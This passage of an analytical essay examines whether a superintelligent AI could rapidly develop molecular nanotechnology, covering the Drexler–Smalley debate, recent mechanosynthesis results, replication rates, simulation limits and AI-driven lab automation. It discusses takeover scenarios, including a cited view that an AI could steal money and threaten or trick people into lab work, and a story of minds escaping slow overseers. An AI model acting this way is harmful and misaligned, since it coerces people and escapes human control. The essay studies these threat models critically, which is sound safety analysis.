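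In an exchange of letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler told Smalley that he had never proposed fingers that would hold each atom separately. His machines would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right place. The other atoms in the molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without holding each atom.

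Smalley agreed that enzymes could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they need water. An assembler that works in water can't make anything unstable in water, and biology has never made steel, copper or a silicon crystal. If the assembler worked without water, Drexler would have to explain what chemistry it used.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together and hold them in the right alignment, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He claimed that with well-chosen ingredients, each device could carry out about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches a bit. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the ingredients, the position or the target.

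Smalley was not convinced. He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had never seen a good argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because his proposal didn't use fingers. Smalley's point about the short list was harder to answer, because it could be settled only by trying the reactions, and hardly anyone had. His objection about water doesn't apply to engineered cells, which work in water. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of bone and wood don't refute that objection, because Smalley had already conceded that biology can make both.

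### Heat, friction and surface forces

The physicist Richard Jones objected to the machinery more than to the chemistry. The Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), a summary of his article in *Physics World*, gives three reasons why Drexler's machines would be difficult to build. At the nanoscale, water behaves like thick syrup, so a moving part stops almost as soon as the push ends. The surrounding molecules constantly knock the machine about (Brownian motion). Surfaces that come close together also tend to stick.

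Jones thinks supporters of stiff molecular machines underestimate how hard it would be to make parts fit closely while everything is shaking, though he doesn't think such machines would break the laws of physics. Biological machines are floppy, and many of them use the shaking to do their work. In *The future of nanotechnology*, he therefore calls the idea of replicators devouring the Earth "probably wide of the mark" but expects other radical forms of nanotechnology to be possible. For example, engineers could put biological motors into artificial structures or apply biology's design methods to synthetic materials. Either would fall between redesigned cells and Drexler's machines.

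Heat doesn't rule out precise positioning. Scanning probe microscopes, which feel or move atoms with a very sharp tip held close to a surface, have positioned their tips to within an atom's width at room temperature for decades, according to a reply in the online discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech*. But the tip is attached to a large, rigid instrument, while a molecular gear would have only other small parts to hold it steady, which is why Drexler wanted stiff materials.

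Friction may be worse than Drexler assumed in *Nanosystems*. One critic compared the book's figures with later simulations and measurements and found that some of the best molecular bearings, made of carbon tubes nested inside each other, seem to have orders of magnitude more friction. This would make the machines slower, but not necessarily useless. If drag is proportional to speed, a machine with a hundred times the friction has to run ten times slower to give off the same heat.

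In 2006, a US National Research Council committee reviewed the idea and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such factories could use, how often they would make mistakes, or how fast and efficiently they would run. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to practice. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a short overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible or how anyone would develop it.

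*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* takes this lack of consensus as a reason to side with Drexler. A proof of impossibility would have to rule out every one of the many possible designs, along with anything else that had similar effects. The paper suggests that such a proof would amount to showing that existing biology is close to the best possible. This is a good argument against dismissing nanotechnology altogether, but a weaker one for the diamond-like version, because many of the other possible designs would be easier to build.

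### What laboratories have built

Researchers have moved single atoms since around 1990, when a team at IBM used a scanning probe microscope to spell the company's initials in xenon atoms. In 2003 another team moved chosen silicon atoms across a silicon surface using mechanical force alone. Pushing atoms across a surface is much easier than picking them up and bonding them into a structure. In 1986 Drexler predicted molecular assemblers within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, and by 2016 nobody had built anything close.

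The Nanofactory Collaboration made the most direct attempt. It planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, build complex structures with it and learn to run many builders in parallel by about 2023, and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. Its theorists designed a tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In their early simulations, the tool failed to release the pair four times out of five, according to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. Two tools that touched could also fuse and become useless.

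Only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, joined the project. The team spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, the operator can often restore it by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is much harder, so the researchers had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The team then turned to silicon and built a mechanical switch a few atoms in size. In 2023 the reviewer, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, judged the research "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all.

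The research has since revived. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers list both Freitas and Merkle as authors, inverted the usual arrangement of a scanning tunneling microscope. It covers a silicon surface with scattered upright molecules and moves a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule serves as both the microscope's tip and a carrier for the atoms to be delivered. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) reports using one of these molecules to remove a single hydrogen atom from the chip.

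Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used the method to add carbon. Each carrier is a tiny diamond-like cage with three legs and a germanium atom at the top. A pair of carbon atoms stands on the germanium, with an iodine atom protecting the end. The work takes place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, about −269°C, and goes as follows:

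1. The researchers find a suitable spot on the chip, where a layer of hydrogen covers the silicon and keeps it from reacting. They knock off two hydrogen atoms with pulses of voltage, which exposes two reactive silicon atoms.
2. Away from that spot, they use a higher voltage to remove the iodine from a carrier, leaving the carbon pair ready to react.
3. They line up the carrier with the two silicon atoms and turn off the voltage, so that only mechanical movement can drive the reaction.
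4. They bring the chip and the carrier together and pull them apart again, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time. After each attempt they take an image to see whether anything has changed.
5. When the two are close enough, the carbon bonds to a silicon atom. As they separate, the bond between the carbon and the germanium breaks. The carbon pair stays on the chip, tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom.
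6. The researchers move to a fresh carrier and use it to take a picture of the result.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team repeated it to place nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair on top of one already in place, which produced a chain of four carbon atoms. Making two such chains side by side takes four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of building the eight-atom pattern without a mistake.

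The same company's work on bare silicon is a small test of the argument between Smalley and Drexler. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report 197 attempts at pulling the carrier away from the middle of a pair of silicon atoms. The carrier left its carbon behind in 107 of them, but in many other cases it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The bond between the carbon and the germanium is almost exactly as strong as the new bond between the carbon and the silicon, so it was hard to predict which would break. These results fit Smalley's warning that pushing molecules together would often give the wrong reaction.

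The team then changed the ingredients, as Drexler had recommended. It replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool never left its carbon behind, and it removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. The list of reliable reactions is still short but growing, and researchers can lengthen it by redesigning the tools.

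These results make one claim in the 2023 review out of date, that placing a single carbon pair on a surface had proved too hard. They provide little evidence about diamond, because the surface was silicon. They also leave Jones's objection about heat mostly untested, because thermal energy at room temperature is about 75 times as great as at 4 kelvin and four times as great as at 77 kelvin. The evidence comes from one company, which identifies its structures by comparing blurry images with simulations.

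### The distance to a general builder

A ribosome-sized machine would have about 100,000 atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take 50,000 steps. Even if only one step in 10,000 went wrong, fewer than 1% of such machines would come out without a flaw. At the 93% success rate for a single carbon pair, the chance of completing even the first hundred steps would be less than one in a thousand. Blue and colleagues achieved a hundred successes in a row, but a tool that fails one time in a hundred could easily do the same.

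Builders can correct some of these errors. Blue and colleagues sometimes knocked a silicon atom loose by accident, then picked it up with another tool. A good design could also tolerate a few misplaced atoms. But somebody would have to show that correction works over thousands of steps without a person or an AI checking an image at each step.

Speed is a bigger problem. A gram of carbon contains about 50 billion trillion atoms, so one microscope placing two atoms every second would need about 800 trillion years to make a gram. This is why Drexler's proposals depend on builders that can make more builders. The present equipment is far from being able to copy itself. Each carrier is used up after delivering one pair of carbon atoms, and chemists make the replacements in bulk by ordinary methods. The microscope, the vacuum chamber and the refrigerator are also vastly larger than anything built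 with them. A self-copying version would have to make all of this equipment or do without it.

DNA machines have the opposite strengths. The strands fold themselves into cubes, spheres or tiny flasks in solution, so chemists can make enormous numbers at once. One team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. Other chemists have built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule, swings it across and puts it down when the acidity of the liquid changes. But these machines can do only what their shape allows.

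The microscope can carry out a chosen reaction at a chosen place, but only one at a time. DNA folding works on a huge scale but produces simple devices. Ribosomes are programmable and work on a large scale, but they make only proteins. To get a general builder, researchers could try to make something that multiplies as precise as the microscope, or to make ribosomes work with more materials. The second approach starts with a machine that cells already copy when they reproduce, and AI already helps researchers design new proteins. But titotal doubts that a wobbly biological machine would hold a reactive tool better than a computer-controlled one, or that it would stop two tools from sticking together.

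In comments under the 2023 review, Kokotajlo put the chance that a general-purpose, self-copying nanofactory of diamond-like material is possible in principle at about 80%, while titotal put it between 0 and 10%. Their estimates were much closer when they allowed any material. Kokotajlo's rose to 95%. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal gave more than 95%, but only for something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria, and had no idea how much more impressive it could be.

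Both of them admitted that these numbers are guesses, and the numbers predate the experiments in Ottawa. But even Kokotajlo thought there was only about a 5% chance that superintelligences would build the diamond-like version, because a material that was good enough would probably take far less work. An AI that ruled out diamond would probably try another material.

### How fast machines can copy themselves

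The speed of replication depends on how much energy it takes to make a machine and how quickly the machine can use energy. The commenter who described the microbe's limitations worked this out for industry as a whole. Making a kilogram of machinery takes about 100 million joules (100 MJ). A kilogram of machinery typically uses or generates 1 to 10 watts, and a watt is one joule per second. If all this power went into making more machinery, then

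doubling time = energy needed per kilogram ÷ power per kilogram.

The estimate is 10 million seconds (about four months) at 10 watts and 100 million seconds (a little over three years) at 1 watt. The commenter summarised this range as several months to a year, which leaves out the slow end. The estimate assumes that machines are almost never idle and that hardly any output goes to consumers.

Solar panels provide a rough check on the doubling time. A panel takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it. If the machines it powers took about as much energy to make as the panel did, the system would double in roughly two years. Much of the energy goes into the glass, so thinner panels could shorten the doubling time considerably. When Davidson asked for sources, the commenter cited studies of self-replicating factories on the Moon and asteroids, two of which largely ignore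 electronics. The commenter had rarely seen an estimate for a complete industrial system on Earth. Still, this method starts from energy and Binder's starts from prices, so their agreement on something like a year is more convincing than agreement between two estimates based on factory costs.

Organisms multiply faster partly because their raw materials need less work. A bacterium in a rich broth takes in amino acids and sugars that other organisms have already made. The commenter compared this to a factory that finds finished parts on the ground. Plants have to start from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts, which takes more energy, but they don't have to crush and melt rock. The table uses the same range of power for each kind of raw material. The commenter gave the middle figure only as tens of megajoules, so 30 is an illustration.

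| Raw material | Energy per kilogram | Doubling time at 10 watts per kilogram | Doubling time at 1 watt per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made organic molecules | 1 MJ | 28 hours | 12 days |
| Air, water and dissolved salts | 30 MJ | 5 weeks | 11 months |
| Rock and ore | 100 MJ | 4 months | 3 years |

On these figures, an engineered organism could multiply a hundred times faster than a factory just by eating better food. But once the replicators had used up the available plants and animals, they would have to make their own organic molecules, and they would have to process rock to get most metals, as industry does.

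Davidson's counterexample was duckweed, a small floating plant that makes its own food from sunlight. The commenter found measured doubling times of 1.3 to 4.5 days, with a few reports of less than a day, much faster than the five weeks in the table. Duckweed grows this fast by using far more power for its weight. Dry plant matter stores very roughly 20 MJ per kilogram, so to double in 1.3 days a plant has to capture more than 100 watts per dry kilogram. Duckweed can do this because it is little more than a thin green leaf. Nearly every cell gathers light or absorbs nutrients, and the plant puts almost nothing into stems, wood or deep roots.

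So a replicator can double in days without ready-made food, but only if it stays thin and spread out. This weakens the argument that small machines multiply faster because they have more surface for their weight. When billions of small machines pile up, the ones in the middle can exchange heat and material only through their neighbours, so the pile behaves like one large object. An elephant's cells are also tiny machines, and they run slowly because they are packed together. Large machines can also be flat, as solar panels are, so the shape of the whole system may matter more than the size of its parts.

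### Could they double every hour?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence with Drexler's technology could make tiny factories that feed on sunlight and air and double every hour. They consider this rate conservative because some organisms double faster. But those organisms usually live on ready-made food, and even the fastest alga they mention takes two hours to double.

At 30 MJ per kilogram, doubling in an hour takes about 8,300 watts for every kilogram of machines. That is not obviously impossible, since Drexler argued that small mechanisms can run extremely fast, but supplying the power is difficult. Full midday sun provides about 1,000 watts per square metre. Even machines that used all of it could double every hour only while their mass stayed below about 120 grams per square metre, which as solid diamond would be a film about a third as thick as a sheet of paper. If they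 captured a tenth of the light, the film would have to be ten times thinner, and in either case they would stop at night.

Hourly doubling is thus more plausible for a few machines in bright sunlight, or for a nanofactory connected to a gas pipe and a power station, than for a large population outdoors. As machines covered more of the available surface, they would have to multiply more slowly. Freitas once calculated that runaway replicators could black out the sky in less than three days. Yudkowsky and Soares now treat this as a mid-range estimate, and think the fastest possible time could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

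Much slower replicators would still outgrow robots. A gram of cells that doubled every day would reach a million tonnes in forty days if it had enough food, light and space, while a robot economy that doubled every year would grow by 8% in that time. But a million tonnes of algae can't make a computer chip, and Davidson pointed out that replicators also have to be able to build the machines that build everything else. He and Hadshar thought fruit flies might be too weak and simple for that, so they also considered rats, which take about six weeks to double.

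## How much of the work could be done without experiments, and who would do the rest

A superintelligence that wanted molecular machines would have to design them, and then someone or something would have to make and test them. If design were nearly all of the work, it would hardly matter who did the rest. Much of Premise 2's appeal comes from this idea, since robots need factories but a molecular machine might need little more than the right design.

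Yudkowsky has held a version of this view for almost twenty years. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he wrote that a sufficiently powerful intelligence may need only a short time, by human standards, to achieve molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares now describe the engineering as "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and don't expect the testing phase to be very long. They call this their best guess.

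Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, also from 2008, shows what he has in mind. The stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a pattern that encodes a binary message. The first picture takes a month and a half to arrive, and the second comes ten years later. By then physicists have two rival theories of the world in the first picture, and they use the second to choose between them. Humanity eventually concludes that its own universe is a simulation and that the aliens running it are slow and not very bright. Humanity persuades the aliens to give it internet access, then gets an unwitting helper to assemble the first of three generations of molecular machines. This takes humanity half a billion years, which is three days for the aliens.

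In the story, the aliens represent us and the humans represent the AI. The humans think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, which gives them about half a billion years of thought in three days. Yudkowsky and Soares now suggest that a superintelligence on existing hardware would think at least 10,000 times as fast as we do, which would give it about 80 years of thought in three days. Many scientists could do a life's work in 80 years, but that is far less time than the humans in the story have.

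The story's moral is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. In 2023 titotal argued that three frames would not be enough to deduce the theory. In the discussion that followed, one reader pointed out that general relativity probably takes less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain megabytes. Another replied that many other explanations would fit the same images.

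This dispute matters little for nanotechnology, because an AI that can read the internet can look up general relativity, and the quantum physics that governs molecules is about a century old. The hard part is working out what those laws imply for a particular machine.

### How thinking can save time

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to their book, describes a three-hour shopping trip with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, but no car could cut it below the hour spent in the shop.

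Research works the same way:

project time = thinking time ÷ speed of thought + number of rounds × time per round.

A round here is a batch of experiments whose results the designers need before they can plan the next batch. Suppose a human team would need ten years for a project, seven for thinking and three for thirty rounds of about five weeks each. If an AI thinks a thousand times as fast, the seven years shrink to less than three days, but the project still takes three years. If the AI's designs are also good enough that it needs only three rounds, the project takes less than four months. Once the thinking takes only days, reducing the number of rounds shortens the project far more than thinking even faster does.

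Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways the AI could get by with fewer or shorter rounds of experiments. It might find the answer in old data, or replace a slow test with a quick one. It might run many cheap, unreliable tests at once, or combine several experiments and do the extra work of separating the results. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Engineers did something similar with the first GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

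How much people experiment also depends on how much time and money each test takes. Software engineers test constantly because a failed test wastes almost none of either. Space engineers can't launch a new probe every week, so they spend years getting each one right, usually testing its parts many times on the ground. So a probe that works on its first flight is evidence that designers can skip testing the finished machine, but much weaker evidence that they can skip testing the parts.

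The Einstein example has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eight years passed before astronomers tested general relativity on new data, in the eclipse of 1919, and that nobody needed to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But in 1911, eight years before the eclipse, Einstein had only an early version of the theory, which predicted half the correct bending of starlight. He found the right value in 1915 through further theoretical work, before anyone had measured it. This supports their claim about the power of thought, but it also shows that a brilliant theorist's first answer can be wrong by a factor of two. General relativity is also a compact theory about a few large objects, whereas a molecular machine has thousands of parts that all affect one another.

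### What experiments would still have to settle

In comments under a 2022 post by Drexler, one participant told Yudkowsky that he kept leaving out the intermediate steps to nanotechnology and the large amount of labour, probably by robots, that they would take. The published research on nanoscale effects comes from laboratories with different equipment and technicians. The participant thought that even a superintelligence couldn't combine such messy results into a simulation good enough to replace the research, because it could list every possible world that fit the weak evidence but wouldn't know which one was real.

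An AI doesn't necessarily need many experiments to narrow down a long list of possibilities. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky writes that each additional bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities. At that limit, twenty yes-or-no tests could pick one possibility out of a million, and most instruments record far more than one bit at a time. But the AI can approach the limit only if the true possibility is on its list, the results contain little noise, and it can calculate what results each possibility would produce, which is the hardest condition to meet for molecular machines.

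In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats intelligence as one factor of production among several. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the five limits he had in mind: experiments take real time, some problems need new data, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and nobody can break the laws of physics.

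Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but he expects it to find ways around most of them later. He also thinks that making AI even smarter would help less than people imagine, for the same reasons. Several readers objected that he seems to picture AIs only a bit smarter than the best humans and perhaps a hundred times faster. One doubted that anyone could be confident the bottlenecks can't be sped up, given that AI would think about them more than civilisation has ever thought about any subject. Another thought that nanotechnology would itself make experiments faster. That seems right for later generations of machines, but the first generation has to be built in laboratories without nanotechnology.

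An AI may need laboratory data before it can simulate living cells. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* identifies the speed of experiments and the complexity of biology as the most important limits on progress. Overcoming them would let researchers collect the data for a virtual cell, a computer model they could experiment on instead of a real cell. On this account, an AI couldn't use a virtual cell to avoid the laboratory work, because building one requires the data from that work.

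One forecaster goes further and doubts that AI could become superintelligent at such tasks without doing them. The forecaster argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. If so, much of the slow laboratory work would have to be done before a superintelligence could be an expert at laboratory science. The commenter's argument would still hold once premise 1 was true, but that would take longer.

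### What a computer can calculate

In principle, chemistry follows from the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave around atoms. A perfect solution would show which bonds form and which break, but its size makes it hard to compute. Electrons repel one another, so physicists can't work out each one separately and have to consider every combination of positions.

Suppose they divide a small region into ten points along each of its three directions. One electron could be at any of 1,000 points. Two electrons have a million combinations, and every further electron multiplies the number by another 1,000. With *K* points in each direction and *N* electrons, the number of combinations is

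*K*³ᴺ.

The smallest repeating unit of table salt has 28 electrons, which gives 10⁸⁴ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Handling each additional electron would take a computer a thousand times as powerful.

Physicists therefore solve easier equations. The most popular method, density functional theory, tracks how densely electrons fill each part of the space and ignores their individual combinations, but physicists then have to approximate how the electrons affect one another. The simplest approximation calculates these effects as if the electrons were spread evenly. Another method, called GW, represents the interactions more accurately, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, compared with the cube for the simple method.

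| Electrons | Simple approximation | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

These figures assume a 128-core computer that needs a minute for the easiest case, and they ignore other differences between the methods. Ten thousand electrons corresponds to only about 2,500 carbon atoms, counting just the electrons that take part in bonds, so even Drexler's gear would be too big. A data centre with a million times the computing power could in theory cut the 19,000 years to a week, but simulating a machine ten times larger would then take about 190 years.

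The slower method doesn't give exact answers either. One common test is to predict the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, which determines, for example, the colour of an LED. The simple approximation often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, the full version of GW was much better but was still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Nobody could guarantee an answer within 1% for an unfamiliar material.

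Someone building molecular machines would care less about band gaps than about how much energy it takes to start a reaction. Reaction rates depend exponentially on that energy, so an error of 0.1 electronvolts, about 3% of the strength of a bond between two carbon atoms, makes the predicted rate at room temperature wrong by a factor of about 50. The Ottawa researchers had this problem with their two nearly equal bonds.

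A designer can avoid many such close calls, as the Ottawa team did by redesigning its tool. A superintelligence could search for reactions in which the intended outcome is so strongly favored that a rough calculation would be enough. Materials scientists already use rough calculations to rule out most candidates, then apply slower methods to the rest and make only the last few in a laboratory. A better designer would make this screening more effective.

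A superintelligence might also find better approximations. Researchers train machine-learning models on the results of density functional theory calculations to get similar answers for larger systems much faster, but these models also reproduce the errors in those calculations. Other researchers use machine learning to improve the approximations within the theory itself. Quantum computers might one day solve some of these problems more directly. But some problems may have no solution method that is both fast and accurate, so even a superintelligence might not be able to calculate everything it needed.

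### From a molecule's shape to what a machine does

A superintelligence could know a molecule's exact structure and still not know how it would behave. Most molecular machines work by changing shape, and a simulation that follows every atom has to advance in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. A bacterial ribosome takes about a twentieth of a second to add one amino acid. Simulating that would take about 25 trillion steps, and at each step the simulation would have to calculate the forces on more than 100,000 atoms and the water around them.

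Researchers can also simplify these calculations by treating most atoms as balls connected by springs, using quantum methods only where bonds form or break, and skipping long periods in which nothing seems to happen. But those periods are also when parts stick together, fold wrongly or meet a molecule that the designer forgot to include. Even a perfect calculation needs the right starting point. For example, a textbook gives the properties of pure silicon, but a real chip has impurities, and somebody has to measure where they are.

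Drexler's stiff machines, which would work in a vacuum, are easier to model because they contain no water and their parts can move in only a few ways. But chemists are furthest from being able to build them. Living cells are easy to grow and change but very hard to predict, because thousands of kinds of molecules interact in them at once. An AI that wanted to avoid experiments would therefore prefer Drexler's machines, though existing laboratories are better suited to working with cells. No kind of nanotechnology yet offers both advantages, so anyone who combines the easy design of Drexler's machines with the easy manufacture of cells will overestimate the case for the direct route.

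### How well AI designs proteins

Proteins fall between these two, and they provide the best evidence so far on how many experiments AI can save. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted how most of the proteins in a blind test fold, though it was nowhere near superintelligent. Yudkowsky's critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could do this. AlphaFold 2 depended on experiments that people had already done. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured over several decades, and didn't solve the Schrödinger equation for each protein.

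Designers have since used AlphaFold in reverse, to find a protein that would fold into a useful shape. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025) designed binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target. Between 10% and 100% of their designs worked, depending on the target, without mass screening or further rounds of improvement. A few years earlier, designers often had to test thousands of candidates to find a few that stuck.

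Antibodies are harder to design because they grip their targets with floppy loops. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (Chai Discovery, 2025) reports tests of up to 20 designs against each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs worked, and half of the targets got at least one working design in a single round that took less than two weeks. If each design had an independent 16% chance of working, 20 designs would include at least one success about 97% of the time. That only half of the targets got one suggests that the model did well on some targets and poorly on others. Making more designs of the same kind would not help much with the targets it did poorly on, though a smarter designer might succeed there.

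A binder only has to stick to its target, but an enzyme has to hold a molecule, change it, release it and be ready to start again. In *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (2025), Lauko, Pellock and colleagues used AI to design enzymes that split a particular kind of bond in several steps. They tested more than 300 designs over repeated rounds, and only a minority carried out the whole reaction. The crystal structures they measured matched the designs to within a tenth of a nanometre. To get enzymes that worked well, they had to check how the active part of the protein would be arranged at each step, as well as whether the protein would fold correctly.

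The success rate drops further for anything that reproduces. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for a small virus that infects only bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked. All of them were variations on a natural virus that biologists have studied for decades, and which depends on a bacterium's ribosomes to copy itself. Still, a success rate of about one in twenty is remarkable, because a single bad gene could ruin the whole genome.

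These studies don't measure exactly the same skill, and Chai Discovery was testing its own product. But they all involve AI far below superintelligence, and they suggest that the direct route doesn't depend on getting everything right the first time. Suppose a machine needs ten new proteins and each design has a 50% chance of working. If the laboratory makes one design for each protein, the chance that all ten work is about one in a thousand. If it makes ten designs for each, the chance of getting at least one working version of every protein is about 99%. That takes 100 tests in a single round, which is a small job for an ordinary laboratory.

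This calculation is optimistic because, as the Chai results show, ten versions of a protein may all fail for the same reason. The parts also have to work together. Ten proteins can interact in 45 pairs, and fifty in 1,225. A bacterial ribosome has more than fifty proteins, along with long strands of RNA. No study has shown that AI can design something like that from scratch, even with many rounds of experiments.

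It can also be hard to tell how much an AI contributed to a discovery. Suppose an AI identified a new enzyme after a laboratory had given it years of unpublished results. We could learn little from the discovery about how many experiments the AI could have avoided, because people would already have done the experiments it relied on. Finding an enzyme in nature is also a different task from designing one.

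### Who would do the laboratory work

A superintelligence could start by paying people who already work in laboratories to do the remaining experiments. It could plan the experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. It might work openly for a company that owned the laboratory. One participant in an online discussion thought that a superintelligence could also earn or steal a lot of money within weeks, then hire people all over the world or persuade, threaten or trick them into working for it.

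Another participant replied that any technology able to free the AI from human supply chains would still take at least a year of real-world experiments. Both could be right, because hiring more technicians lets the AI run more experiments at once but doesn't shorten a round that depends on waiting for cells to grow.

Human technicians also have skills that the AI may lack. Like workers in a chip factory, they know things about their machines that nobody has written down, and they notice when a liquid looks cloudy or a pump sounds wrong. An AI that hired them would get this knowledge at once, while one that built robots would have to find a way to transfer it to them. But people need sleep and don't always do a task the same way twice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find humans painfully slow and to look for devices that respond to its instructions directly.

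An AI could operate some laboratory instruments without hands. A scanning probe microscope, for example, moves its tip in response to electrical signals, and its operator already works at a computer. People would still have to prepare the chips, put them into the vacuum chamber and repair the equipment, but they would not have to be there for every reaction.

Automated laboratories go further by moving the samples as well. The best-known early example, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixes powders, heats them and measures the result with X-rays. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the data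 and concluded that the laboratory hadn't discovered any new materials. They thought that most of the supposed successes were probably known materials whose atoms were arranged less neatly than those of the predicted ones. The robot arms had worked properly, and the mistake was in interpreting the X-ray measurements, which a superintelligence should do much better.

A larger test came in February 2026. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* describes how OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. In six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and brought the cost 40% below the best earlier result. People still prepared the ingredients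 and loaded the machines.

This work was close to ideal for automation because every test used the same procedure on the same protein, with only the recipe changing, and the machines could measure success automatically. Nanotechnology research would often need procedures that nobody had used before, and someone would then have to set up the machines differently or build new ones. The two companies behind the experiment also had an interest in its success. Still, an AI ran thousands of experiments with little manual work by people, and no part of the process required a humanoid robot.

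### What a humanoid would add

A humanoid robot could do the manual work around a laboratory's instruments, such as opening a freezer, carrying a tray between two machines or replacing a blocked tube. People often still do these jobs in automated laboratories, and a robot with a human shape could take them over without anyone having to rebuild the room. It would still need instruments to handle molecules, as a person does, because its fingers would be millions of times too big.

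One of Amodei's readers thought that even if nanotechnology proved impossible, human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. That could be true where hands-on work takes up nearly all the time. But suppose a five-week round of experiments includes four days of hands-on work, and the rest is spent growing cells, waiting for deliveries and running instruments. Robots that did the hands-on work ten times as fast would save less than four days out of 35. Robots that worked through the night might save a few more days, but so would a second shift of technicians.

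The AI would usually gain more by improving the slow step itself. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. The overall time saved was modest, but researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after they had improved their methods and equipment, and were working many times faster than at the beginning. They used automated DNA sequencers, which are stationary machines that don't need legs.

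## When building robots first would be the faster way

According to premise 4, an AI that doesn't build nanotechnology straight away will never build it. This is true if nanotechnology is impossible, but it might be possible and still out of reach because today's laboratories, instruments, power stations or computers are too few or too crude. An AI that concluded this would have a good reason to build something else first.

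Spaceflight was once in this position. As Denain and Ho recount, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. A superintelligence in 1903 could have checked Tsiolkovsky's equation instantly, but it would still have needed better pumps and alloys, and large supplies of liquid oxygen, to launch anything.

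### How long to keep building

An AI in this position would have to decide how much to build before it turned to research. The following model is only an illustration. Let *A* be the number of years the research would take with the capacity the AI has today, which depends mostly on how many experiments it needs. Let *T* be the doubling time of a robot economy, which several forecasters put at about a year. If the AI spends *s* years building robots and then uses everything they have built for research, the whole project takes

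total time = *s* + *A* ÷ 2^(*s*/*T*).

With a doubling time of one year, an extra month of building raises capacity by about 6% and shortens the research by nearly as much. This saves time only if the research would otherwise take more than about 17 months. In general, if *T* is the doubling time, the AI should keep building until the research would take *T* ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times, and then switch to research. If the research would take less than that with the AI's initial capacity, it should start the research immediately.

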